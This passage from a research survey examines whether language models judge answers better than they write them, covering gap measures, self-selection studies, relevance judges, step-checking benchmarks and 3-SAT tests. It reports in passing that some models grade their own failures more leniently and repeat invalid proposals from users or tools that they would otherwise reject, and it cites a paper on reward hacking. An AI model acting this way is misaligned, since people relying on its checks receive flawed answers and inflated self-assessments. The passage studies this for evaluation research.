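The measured gap depends on the choice of *w*, even when the model's scores are the same. Suppose a model names the Black Sea 60% of the time and the Adriatic 40% of the time, and scores these answers 8 and 4 out of 10. Using the scores as weights gives 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 for the Black Sea and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for the Adriatic, so the Black Sea's share rises from 60% to 75%, a gap of 15 points. A filter that discards answers scoring below 5 raises the share from 60% to 100%, a gap of 40 points.

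Song and colleagues note that the gap must be positive if, for every question, the weights correlate positively with true quality. To see why, write *u* for true quality and average over the model's answers to one question. Reweighting changes the average quality from E[*u*] to E[*wu*]/E[*w*], so

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[wu]}{\mathbb{E}[w]} - \mathbb{E}[u] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

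For a filter, the covariance is *p*(1 − *p*)(*T* + *N* − 1), which equals the best-of-two gain. E[*w*] is the share of answers that the judge accepts. The judge in the first example accepts half the answers, so filtering gains twice as much as best-of-two. A stricter judge can produce a bigger gap, but the developer has to generate more answers for each one kept.

Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance to a perfect score and then averages the results. They give the example of a model that is already 99% accurate, which can gain at most one percentage point. Its few remaining errors are probably subtle, so its absolute gap could be small even if it judges answers well. In their experiments, only the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of pretraining computation, and only for some ways of eliciting the verdict.

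The measures disagree sharply when applied to the three judges above:

| Measure | Writer 40% right, *T* = 0.8, *N* = 0.7 | Writer 90% right, *T* = 0.8, *N* = 0.3 | Writer 10% right, judge rejects 90% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy minus writer's | +34 points | −15 points | +72 points |
| Gain from best-of-two | +12 points | +0.9 points | 0 |
| Gain from filtering | +24 points | +1.1 points | 0 |
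| Relative gap, with filtering | 40% | 11% | 0 |

Subtracting the writer's accuracy from the judge's gives the random judge the highest score and a useful judge a negative one. The other three measures identify the same judges as helpful but differ in how much help they attribute to each.

### Choosing from a list of its own answers

The best-known negative result comes from Jiang and colleagues, who had models pick the best of their own answers from a numbered list. The writing score, *S*<sub>gen</sub>, was the average quality of an answer drawn at random from the list, and the judging score, *S*<sub>disc</sub>, was the average quality of the chosen one. Their measure is the difference:

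$$\text{DG-DIFF} = S_{\text{disc}} - S_{\text{gen}}$$

Picking one of a model's samples at random is equivalent to having it write a single answer, so this is another best-of-*N* measure. A score of zero means the model chose no better than a random pick.

Jiang and colleagues tested 14 models: Phi-3-mini, ten versions of LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. They used four benchmarks:

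- **GSM8K:** 1,319 mathematics word problems.
- **TriviaQA:** 17,944 general knowledge questions, which the models answered from memory.
- **TruthfulQA:** 817 questions, many of which invite popular misconceptions. An answer had to be both true and informative.
- **MT-Bench:** 160 instruction-following tasks, which GPT-4 marked out of ten.

They report that judging was not significantly better than writing in 54 of 56 tests, the exceptions being LLaMA-2-70B and GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA. The total should be 55, since they left out GPT-4-turbo on MT-Bench to avoid having GPT-4 mark itself. The table gives selected results, with the writing score first and the judging score second.

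| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 | 30.5 → 25.8 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 44.0 → 46.2 | 53.2 → 56.4 | 28.9 → 29.4 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 | 48.6 → 49.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.3 → 76.4 | 67.1 → 69.2 | 65.7 → 66.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 | 77.4 → 79.1 |
| Flan-UL2 | 21.6 → 22.1 | 52.7 → 56.9 | 31.3 → 36.1 |

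A test can miss a difference that exists. The strongest models had small positive differences on nearly every benchmark, which suggests a real but slight advantage for judging. The scoring method also contributed to some of the worst results. When a model did not reply with a valid number, Jiang and colleagues gave it the score of the worst answer on the list. LLaMA-2 7B failed to give a valid number on 25.8% of TriviaQA questions. If its answers to those questions were as accurate as usual, this rule could account for up to 9.6 of the 16.9 points it lost.

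The list format doesn't seem to explain the rest of the gap. Jiang and colleagues tried reordering the answers, rewording the instructions, adding worked examples and asking for reasoning, with little effect. They also had two LLaMA-2 Chat models score each answer separately. On GSM8K, the 70B model reached 37.9% this way, against 36.6% when choosing from a list and 42.5% when writing its own answer. But every version relied on the model's written verdicts. Wang and colleagues' work on averaging a judge's possible scores suggests that the probabilities behind those verdicts might have separated the answers better.

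The similarity of the candidates is probably a bigger part of the explanation. The researchers sampled at a fairly low temperature so that every candidate would be likely under the model. When the answers on a list are all right or all wrong, choosing between them can't change the score. If only 5% of lists had both right and wrong answers, even a perfect judge would raise the score by less than five points.

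The wrong answers on the mixed lists are plausible enough that the same model wrote them. Jiang and colleagues made some of these easier to reject. For TriviaQA, they replaced wrong answers with correct answers to other questions, and for GSM8K they multiplied or divided wrong numbers by 100. Judging improved on both benchmarks, and on TriviaQA the models were much better at judging answers than at writing them. The models could therefore choose from a list when the errors were obvious. The result doesn't show whether the original errors were hard to reject because they resembled the right answers or because the model believed them.

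Two models from Google's Flan family, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, were significantly better at judging answers than writing them on both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Their pretraining included filling in missing stretches of text, whereas the other models learned to predict the next token. Jiang and colleagues suggest that next-token training may help writing more than judging, but they caution that the Flan models also differ in training data and other ways. This explanation is still a guess because it rests on only two such models.

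The results are also compatible with the positive gaps that Saunders and colleagues found. Their judges were trained on human verdicts and produced graded scores, while Jiang and colleagues prompted general-purpose models for a single choice. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

### Why a model's writing probability is not its belief

Ranking answers by how likely the model is to write them is an unreliable substitute for asking for its verdict, because a low probability can mean either that the model rates an answer as less likely to be correct or that people rarely give it. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but a model asked to name one will say helium far more often.

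Rodriguez and colleagues derive a correction by imagining a rational agent that is unsure which answers are right. Let **v** be a complete list that marks every possible answer as right or wrong, and let *p*(**v**) be the probability that the agent gives to that list. The agent's belief that answer *y* is right is the total probability of the lists that mark it right:

$$p_V(y) = \sum_{\mathbf v:\, v_y=1} p(\mathbf v)$$

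When someone asks for a right answer, the agent says *y* with probability π(*y* | **v**), which is zero if **v** marks *y* wrong. When someone asks for a wrong answer, it says *y* with probability π′(*y* | **v**), which is zero if **v** marks *y* right. The overall probabilities of writing *y* in response to the two requests are

$$p_G(y) = \sum_{\mathbf v:\, v_y=1} p(\mathbf v)\,\pi(y\mid\mathbf v), \qquad p_{G'}(y) = \sum_{\mathbf v:\, v_y=0} p(\mathbf v)\,\pi'(y\mid\mathbf v)$$

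Let *a*(*y*) be the average of π over the lists that mark *y* right, which measures how readily the agent says *y* when it believes it. Let *b*(*y*) be the average of π′ over the lists that mark *y* wrong. Then *p<sub>G</sub>* = *p<sub>V</sub>* · *a* and *p<sub>G′</sub>* = (1 − *p<sub>V</sub>*) · *b*. Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives

$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1-p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)} \cdot \frac{b(y)}{a(y)}$$

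If *y* is equally common in both settings, *a* and *b* cancel. Taking logarithms leaves the corrected score, log *p<sub>G</sub>*(*y*) − log *p<sub>G′</sub>*(*y*). With some invented numbers, the correction works like this:

| Answer | Belief that it is a noble gas | How readily the agent says it (*a* = *b*) | Probability when asked for a noble gas | Probability when asked for a wrong answer | Ratio |
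|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 99% | 40% | 39.6% | 0.4% | 99 |
| Oganesson | 99% | 0.1% | 0.099% | 0.001% | 99 |
| Hydrogen | 5% | 40% | 2% | 38% | 0.05 |

The agent is about 20 times likelier to write hydrogen than oganesson, even though it is nearly certain that oganesson is right and hydrogen is wrong. The ratio scores helium and oganesson equally and hydrogen far lower. A researcher who relied on raw probabilities would find a conflict between the agent's writing and its judging, even though its beliefs are perfectly consistent.

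The weak point is the assumption that *a* and *b* are equal. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to check. If a question asks for a noble gas, seven elements are right and more than a hundred are wrong, so an answer may have many more alternatives when the model is asked for a wrong one. Ranking answers to one question, though, only requires *b*/*a* to be about the same for all of them. Language models may also be poor at giving wrong answers on request, since developers seldom train them to do it.

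Rodriguez and colleagues therefore tried two versions of the correction. One asks the model for a wrong answer, as in the derivation. The other subtracts the log-probability of the answer without the question, as a rougher measure of how common the text is. They tested how often each score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. For Gemma-2-9b on instructions with checkable requirements, such as including ten placeholders in an email, the rate was 57.5% with raw probability, 64.5% with the wrong-answer version and 81.0% with the no-question version. For naming members of a category, the same model's rates were 66.9% with raw probability, 81.2% with the wrong-answer version and 77.7% with the no-question version.

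Both corrections also improved the ranking of computer programs by a larger model, Gemma-4-31b. But in that test, subtracting the no-question probability lowered the correlation between the writing score and the verdicts the model gave when asked to judge the programs, from 0.34 to 0.22. A score can therefore get better at separating right answers from wrong ones while agreeing less with the model's own verdicts.

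## Relevance: noticing that an answer is off the point

An answer is relevant if it answers the question, follows any instructions that came with it and fits what came before. Relevance is separate from truth, as the Danube examples showed. If someone asks who wrote *Frankenstein*, "Percy Shelley wrote it" is false but relevant. Relevance is also separate from validity. Suppose the reply is instead that *Frankenstein* came out in 1818 and Victoria became queen in 1837, so the novel is older than her reign. That argument is sound but doesn't answer the question.

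Some replies only seem irrelevant. Suppose someone asks "Is the corner shop open?" and is told "It's Sunday." The philosopher H. P. Grice proposed in 1975 that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle, which he spelled out in nine maxims under four headings: quantity, quality, relation (which covers relevance) and manner. The survey *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in* (2023) explains that a speaker can also convey something by appearing to break a maxim. Here, the person asking assumes that the reply is meant to help and works out that the shop closes on Sundays. A judge that looked only for words shared by the question and the reply would reject this answer.

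Omissions are hard to catch for a different reason. Suppose a resident asks for a summary of a council meeting, including whether the new bridge was funded. The summary might report the debates on parking and school meals but never mention the bridge. Every sentence is accurate and about the meeting, so the judge has to compare the whole text with the request to notice what is missing.

Keeping to a broad subject is fairly easy, and even early models managed it. In *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation*, Deng, Kuleshov and Rush (2022) studied long articles generated by the model families GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-Neo (2021). The articles combined topics much as human-written articles do, but their sections came in odd orders, such as two background sections in a row. Versions of GPT-2 up to 13 times larger were better at predicting the next word but no better at ordering sections.

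### Checking an answer against the request

The simplest way to judge relevance is to show the model the request and the answer and ask whether the answer meets the request. The model's verdict can differ sharply from how likely it is to write that answer. In one prompt, Rodriguez and colleagues ask for an email based on the sentence "The boots are warm but a little uncomfortable", with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. The model had a high probability of writing a short email with only a few placeholders, but rejected that email when asked to check it. It accepted another email that followed the instruction, though it was less likely to write it.

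This is partly because longer texts are less probable. If each token has a probability of one half, a 40-token email has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ and a 120-token email has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰. Rodriguez and colleagues add that the failing emails tended to be generic and close to the wording of the prompt. Across the candidate emails for this prompt, Gemma-2-9b's writing probability ranked a correct email above an incorrect one only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Correcting for each text's probability without the prompt raised this to 85%.

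Another model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the emails and made some of them faulty on purpose. The example therefore shows that a model can recognise planted failures, which may be easier to spot than its own. Rodriguez and colleagues also did not test whether the correction improves the single answer a model would give.

### Working back from the answer to the question

Another approach is to ask how well the answer predicts the question. By Bayes' rule, for a question *x* and an answer *y*,

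$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y) + \log p(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given question, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The rest is the same frequency correction that helped with the emails. A reply such as "That depends on many factors" could follow almost any question, so it is poor evidence of which one was asked. An email full of placeholders makes a request for placeholders much easier to guess. Chatbot researchers had used related scores since 2016 to make replies less repetitive.

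*Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained from scratch on text with its tokens in reverse order. Given a reversed answer, this model can assign a probability to the question that came before it. The paper also tests an ordinary model prompted for a question that would lead to the answer.

For each of 805 questions, they sampled 16 answers from Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 and kept the one with the best score. GPT-4 then compared that answer with one of its own. The win rates below adjust for GPT-4's bias toward longer answers.

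| How the answer was chosen | Win rate against GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Single answer, no selection | 24.4% |
| Answer given question, ordinary scoring model | 24.3% |
| Answer given question, Gemini itself | 27.1% |
| Question given answer, ordinary scoring model | 29.2% |
| Question given answer, reverse-trained model | 32.4% |

Scoring the question helped more than scoring the answer, and training in reverse added another three points. But GPT-4 judged overall quality, so better relevance might explain only part of the gain. The scoring model was also separate from the one that wrote the answers, so this tested a relevance signal rather than self-critique.

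A second experiment measured relevance more directly by testing how well models could find passages in the MS MARCO dataset that answer a search query. The reverse-trained model ranked 70% of the correct passages in its top four, compared with 48% for an ordinary model that scored each passage given the query. The difference was much larger for medical documents, where the ordinary model had to predict technical prose from a plain-language question. On a standard measure of ranking quality, the ordinary model scored 3.9 out of 100 and the reverse-trained model scored 43.2.

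Yerram and colleagues tested only short questions with long answers. The method also has predictable weaknesses. "Percy Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*" points to the question about as clearly as the correct answer does, so a reverse score can't be expected to catch the error. A correct answer such as "It's Sunday" would probably score badly because it could answer many other questions.

### Predicting how a listener would react

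A listener's response can also reveal a bad message. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate over the movements of armies and fleets. In one conversation, France asks Italy, "are you moving to spain, spain?", mistaking Italy for another player. Italy replies that it doesn't understand. AutoReply, the method by Shi and colleagues, uses the dialogue model's own prediction of such replies. It flags a message *x* if a telltale reply *r* becomes too likely:

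$$p(r \mid x) > t_r$$

Here *t<sub>r</sub>* is a threshold for that particular reply.

Good telltale replies are hard to write by hand because a reply such as "I don't understand" can also follow a sensible but complicated message. AutoReply instead builds replies one token at a time. At each step, it keeps tokens that are likely after at least 19 of the bad messages in its training data, which rules out replies that suit only one situation. It then discards replies, such as "sounds good", that are not much more likely after bad messages than after good ones. The threshold for each remaining reply is its highest probability after any of the good training messages used for comparison. The replies it found include "i think you meant to send" and "how? you have no fleets". In the main test, AutoReply used 2,805 of these replies and flagged a message when the probabilities of enough of them exceeded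 their thresholds.

Experienced players labelled messages from games between models and marked 12% of them as nonsense. Shi and colleagues compared methods by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of nonsense a method catches with the share of its flags that are right. On the test messages, 14 handwritten replies scored 26.3, AutoReply scored 36.9 and a classifier trained for the task scored 37.5.

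These scores are low, but even a weak judge can be useful as a filter. AutoReply's rates imply that it flagged 36 of the 70 nonsensical messages and 89 of the 518 sensible ones. Discarding every flagged message would raise the share of sensible messages from 88% to about 93%.

AutoReply uses the model's own predictions, but it still depends on human labels. With only 50 good examples for comparison, the search picked "thanks turkey" as a sign of nonsense, because many of the bad messages happened to be addressed to Turkey. The search also took about 24 hours on 200 graphics processors. Many of the messages labelled as nonsense proposed impossible moves or contradicted the state of the board, so the results don't show how well the method detects irrelevance alone. The dialogue model was a version of BART, which dates from 2019.

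### Separate judges for relevance

Before large language models could answer questions about their own output, researchers trained separate models to judge it. In *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, Holtzman and colleagues (2018) based four judges on Grice's maxims, covering repetition, contradiction, relevance and style. The relevance judge was trained to distinguish the real continuation of a passage from a random one from elsewhere. The judges' combined scores guided an older type of language model as it generated text, and human raters preferred the results to text from the same kind of model without the judges.

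*Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) used similar judges for stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. GPT-3 turned a premise into a plan and drafted several versions of each passage. Two small classifiers then ranked the versions, one by coherence with the previous passage and the other by relevance to the current point in the plan. The relevance classifier learned from 2,000 examples that paired a passage with either its own summary or the summary of a different passage. A final step looked for contradictions about characters and edited them out.

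Crowdworkers compared these stories with stories written with parts of the system removed. Each row of the table covers a separate experiment and gives the share of stories they judged relevant to the premise or coherent in plot.

| Full system compared with | Relevant | Coherent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 writing directly | 64.0% vs 44.0% | 60.0% vs 45.7% |
| No ranking of drafts | 63.3% vs 42.7% | 56.0% vs 42.3% |
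| No plan | 63.7% vs 50.7% | 63.3% vs 46.7% |
| No final editing | 59.3% vs 59.3% | 57.3% vs 60.3% |

Ranking the drafts greatly improved relevance. Yang and colleagues removed both classifiers together, along with some simple filters for problems such as repetition, so the relevance classifier's own contribution is unknown. Encouragingly, the gain carried over to a somewhat different standard, since the classifier had scored relevance to the plan and the crowdworkers judged relevance to the original premise.

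The classifier's training examples were fairly easy, though, since a summary of a different passage usually has obvious mismatches. Yang and colleagues still wanted a way to detect passages that drift slowly off topic, or that use the right vocabulary but make no sense in context. Because the classifier judged GPT-3's work, the experiment shows that a relevance judge can improve a model's output, but not whether GPT-3 could have judged its own.

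### How well models judge their own compliance

In the earlier results on instructions, GPT-4 was often better at checking strict word constraints than at meeting them, but no model that Jiang and colleagues tested was significantly better than chance at choosing among its own MT-Bench answers.

More recent studies often use IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), its constraints cover length, keywords and format. These checks are much narrower than a test of relevance. If a prompt asked for an email about boots with ten placeholders, an email about a kettle could still pass the placeholder check.

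Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models released in 2025 judge their own and one another's IFEval answers. The models' verdicts on individual constraints were between 81% and 91% accurate. However, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) notes that advanced models already score close to the maximum on IFEval, so a judge that approved everything might also do well.

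Pombal and colleagues also measured whether models judged themselves more leniently. For each judge, they divided the share of its own failures that it wrongly passed by the average share for unrelated models. Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two models. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53. The ratio measures only relative leniency, so a judge that passed every failure would score 1. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

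Judges can also be too strict. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), researchers used an automated verifier to check whether outputs followed formatting instructions. People then reviewed ten outputs it had passed and ten it had failed, and found that all 20 complied. Ten mistaken rejections are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that an answer can fail the check and still follow the instructions.

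Subtle lapses seem to be the main difficulty. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models' uncertainty estimates reveal when they have failed to follow an instruction. Existing methods struggled, particularly with small errors. Signals from inside the model worked somewhat better but were still inadequate in more complex cases.

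The evidence on self-critique is thinner for relevance than for logic or factual accuracy because relevance rarely has an answer key. Researchers can check a sum against the correct number and a birthday against a reference work. A program can count placeholders, but a person or another model has to judge whether a council summary gave the resident what she needed, and people can reasonably disagree.

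## Logic and internal coherence: finding contradictions and invalid steps

Logic is easier to study than relevance because arithmetic problems and puzzles have answer keys. A judge can check reasoning for contradictory statements, steps that do not follow, or a wrong final answer. Being good at one of these checks does not guarantee being good at the others.

### Three checks on one argument

Consider a short argument about trains:

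1. Every train that stops at Alder also stops at Birch.
2. The 9:15 stops at Birch.
3. So the 9:15 stops at Alder.
4. So a passenger for Alder can take the 9:15.

Step 3 is invalid because the 9:15 could be an express that stops at Birch but skips Alder, and both premises would still be true. None of the four lines contradicts another, so a judge that looks only for contradictions would pass the argument. A judge asked for the first bad step should name step 3, since step 4 follows from it. The conclusion may still be true, if the 9:15 stops at both stations. In that case, a judge that checks only the final answer should accept it, although the argument doesn't support it.

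The earlier answer, in which a barge travels down the Danube to the Caspian Sea, has the opposite fault. Its premise is false, but its reasoning is valid. The conclusion would have to be true if the premise were, so a judge that assesses only logic should pass the answer.

Contradictions can be hard to find too. Suppose a notice states that a shop opens only on weekdays, that it will open on the 14th, and that the 14th is a Saturday. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three can't, so a judge that compared only pairs of statements would miss the problem. A judge that found the contradiction still couldn't tell from the notice which statement is wrong. In general, deciding whether a set of statements can all be true is the satisfiability problem again, with each statement as one of the conditions. If the writer hasn't left too much out, checking a proof is often easier,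 because each step only has to follow from the lines before it.

Most experiments test judges on steps or final answers, so there is less evidence about contradictions alone. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. They told the model to ignore whether a solution was correct when looking for contradictions. Strong writers make fewer of these surface errors, so a check for internal consistency has fewer errors to find in their work, even when the answer is wrong.

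### Locating the first bad step

ProcessBench is a common test of step-checking. According to *GPRM* (2026), the task is to find the earliest critical error in solutions to problems from four mathematics collections, including the school-level GSM8K and the much harder OlympiadBench. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or labelled the solution error-free (*LSR-Ben*, 2026). *LSR-Ben* introduces a similar test for science and logic that also records the type of each error and why the step is wrong.

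*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) gives results for four open models on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench:

| Judge | Error-free solutions passed | Faulty solutions with the first error found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.5% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.3% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94.3% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.3% | 80.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 found the most errors but also faulted about a fifth of the error-free solutions. The task is difficult partly because an error may become visible only some steps after it occurs. For example, a solution might subtract the wrong quantity in its second line and get a negative number of apples in its fifth, and a judge can easily blame the fifth line. The paper's method considers separately where an error shows and where it began, and it generally located first errors better.

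Other judge models do well at finding errors in math solutions. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), a judge model reviewed 200 ProcessBench solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems. It identified the step with the first error in 85 of the 100 faulty solutions and came within one step of it in 94. It correctly found no errors in 97 of the 100 error-free solutions.

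Researchers have since moved to harder material. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses open-ended problems from recent mathematical olympiads, with solutions by leading models. Its marking is strict: a step that builds on an earlier mistake also counts as wrong, so steps 3 and 4 of the train argument would both fail. The main score, balanced F1, combines the share of wrong steps that the judge flags, *N*, with the share of right steps that it passes, *T*:

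$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2NT}{N+T}$$

A judge that passes every step scores zero, and so does one that flags every step.

In *Reasoning Jury*, an Amazon study, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran several 2026 models on the 200 solutions in this test. The solutions averaged about nine steps, four of them wrong. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (73.7), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (71.2), Gemini 3.1 Pro (69.5) and the open model GLM-5.2 (69.4). When Opus 4.6 flagged a step, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 62.5% of the wrong steps. The leading score had also stopped rising. With the benchmark's original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, compared with 85.8 reported for the earlier GPT-5. Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores probably underestimate what the best judges can now do.

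One of the flagged errors shows how a small check can defeat a long argument. A solution relied on the equation

$$r^k + r^{k-1} + \cdots + r - k = 0$$

and stated that every root other than *r* = 1 has an absolute value below 1. For *k* = 2, the left side factors as (*r* − 1)(*r* + 2), so −2 is a root and the statement is false. In fact, it is exactly backwards. If |*r*| ≤ 1, the powers of *r* can add up to *k* only when *r* = 1, so every other root has an absolute value above 1. The solution needed those roots to be small so that their contribution would fade away, and the rest of that case depended on it.

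A model can also find more errors than it catches in a single reading. When Wang and colleagues had three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b review each solution independently and then argue about the results, the score rose from 69.3 for the best copy to 82.3. Most of the improvement from such juries came from combining the errors flagged in each reading, because one reading caught errors that another had missed. Scores were lower on DeltaBench, a test with long stretches of reasoning about science, code and general problems. Opus 4.6 scored 58.4 there, and the three copies together scored 61.5.

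### Right answers with wrong steps

A solution can contain an invalid step and still reach the right final answer, so a judge that checks steps and a judge that checks answers can disagree and both be right. In the study that tested the ProcessBench judge, it located an error in 2,017 solutions by four models. Of these solutions, 231 still reached the right final answer, for example because two errors cancelled out.

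The Amazon team found something similar with 1,920 solutions by the model Nemotron-3-Super to problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. A jury of four other models found at least one defect in 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers, but also in 505 of the 1,536 with right answers. Discarding every flagged solution would raise accuracy among the rest from 80% to about 99%, but would also discard a third of the right answers. Some of that gain would come from dropping hard problems altogether. Nobody checked the individual defects the jury reported, so it is unclear how many of the 505 flags were false alarms and how many were real flaws in solutions that still reached the right answer.

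The experiments that follow count a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, so a judge that rightly objects to a bad step can be marked wrong.

### Self-judging in mathematics

Song and colleagues tested whether models could improve their mathematics by filtering their own answers. They gave questions from GSM8K and MATH to base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once.

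The researchers report that small models gained nothing. For Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every way of asking for the verdict, even though the models answered a fair number of questions correctly. But in the paper's test of combined checks, Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.4 points when the researchers filtered by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", more than the 72B model's 2.4 points. The small model gained less than one point when it wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. The conclusion that small models can't judge themselves therefore holds better for written verdicts than for probabilities.

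For medium and large models, written reasoning was more dependable than the probability of "Correct". Written reasoning always gave a positive gap, while the probability sometimes gave none, even for Qwen-1.5 32B. Requiring an answer to pass several checks helped further. Qwen-2 72B gained 2.1 to 2.5 points with each of three checks used alone, and 3.7 points when answers had to pass all three.

The relative gap grew steadily with pretraining computation when models reasoned and then gave a score out of ten. Song and colleagues conjecture that this gap rises linearly with the logarithm of computation. If so, each tenfold increase in computation would close about the same additional share of the distance to a perfect score, though the share differs between model families.

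### Sudoku

If judging helps most where checking is much easier than solving, Sudoku should be an ideal case. Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles on a 4-by-4 grid, where every row, column and 2-by-2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. To check a finished grid, a judge has to look at twelve groups of four numbers and confirm that the original clues are still in place. The results for Qwen-2 were:

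| Model size | Accuracy of a single answer | Gap from filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| 1.5B | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72B | 8.8% | +17.0 points |

Only the largest models in the study improved substantially, with accuracy rising by 50% to 300%. The 72B model's accuracy almost tripled, to 25.8%. But about three quarters of the grids it kept were still wrong, and a few lines of ordinary code would have rejected all the wrong ones. If the puzzles were equally hard, these figures imply that the model was about 3.6 times as likely to keep a correct grid as an incorrect one.

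Song and colleagues suggest that most models saw plenty of checked mathematics in their training data but little checked Sudoku, so the smaller ones lacked the reasoning needed to apply the rules. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it. Complexity theory wouldn't have predicted the result, since a 4-by-4 grid is trivial for a computer program. The result depended on whether the model could carry out the check at all. These were base models from 2024 or earlier, without the extensive training in reasoning that current models receive.

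### When the writer and the judge both improve

When a model judges its own answers, improving the model changes both its judging and its mistakes. Song and colleagues separated the two effects by using different models as writer and judge within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. A larger judge improved a given writer's answers more, but a given judge improved a larger writer's answers less, because the larger writer's errors were harder to detect. A small judge did not reliably improve a large writer's answers.

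Zhou and colleagues ran a broader study, testing 15 models as both writers and judges on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. They rated each problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. Judges accepted a larger share of right answers on easier problems. The share of wrong answers they rejected did not vary consistently with difficulty, but it fell sharply as the writer got stronger, as in the drop from 68% to 17% described earlier. Two models that reason at length before giving a verdict also caught fewer of the stronger writers' errors, although they caught errors more often on easier problems.

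Difficulty has this effect because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so a judge that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct answer. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's mistaken rejections contained an error in its own solution. Judges that work this way gain little from checking being easier than solving, because they still have to solve the problem.

This method can be worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks the same wrong one. It rejects every right answer, so *T* = 0. If the writer's wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, the judge rejects half of them, so *N* = 0.5. Filtering helps only if *T* + *N* is greater than 1, so here it does harm. Zhou and colleagues found judges below chance on the hardest reasoning problems, some of which had only three options.

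Better problem-solving made a model a better judge mainly on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics, balanced accuracy (the average of *T* and *N*) levelled off at around 65% however capable the judge was. On easy problems, judges that could all find the answer still differed in how well they noticed other models' subtle mistakes.

How much a model gains from judging its own answers depends largely on whether its ability to catch errors keeps up as those errors become subtler. Suppose a model starts out right 40% of the time, accepts 80% of its correct answers (*T* = 0.8) and rejects 70% of its wrong ones (*N* = 0.7). Later versions are right 90% of the time, with *T* = 0.95. If *N* stays at 0.7, keeping only the accepted answers raises accuracy from 90% to 96.6% and removes about two thirds of the remaining error. If *N* falls to 0.3, accuracy reaches only 92.4%, and about three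 quarters of the error remains.

The evidence is mixed on which of these happens. The relative gap rose in Song and colleagues' mathematics tests, which suggests that judging kept pace in base models. Lu and colleagues, whose set included newer models, found that stronger solvers accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained no more from filtering. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Song and colleagues didn't find steady growth in the gap in percentage points either.

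Pairing different models avoids some of this problem. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma-2-9B was 10.3 points behind Gemma-2-27B, but the gap shrank to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, because the smaller model's mistakes were easier to catch.

### Models that repeat answers they would reject

A correct verdict is useful only if it affects the answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested this with twelve open models and random 3-SAT puzzles of 8 to 14 variables. In one set of trials, the model had to solve a puzzle and received a proposed solution, often wrong, from either the user or a solver tool. For example, one proposal made *x*₂ and *x*₄ true and *x*₈ false, which violated the puzzle's condition "not *x*₂, or not *x*₄, or *x*₈". Across about three million trials, the models gave the invalid proposals as their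 own answers 93% to 100% of the time.

In separate trials, the same twelve models classified proposals as valid or invalid. Eleven rejected at least 90% of the invalid proposals, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. Qwen3-32B rejected all of them, but it had repeated every one when asked to solve the puzzle.

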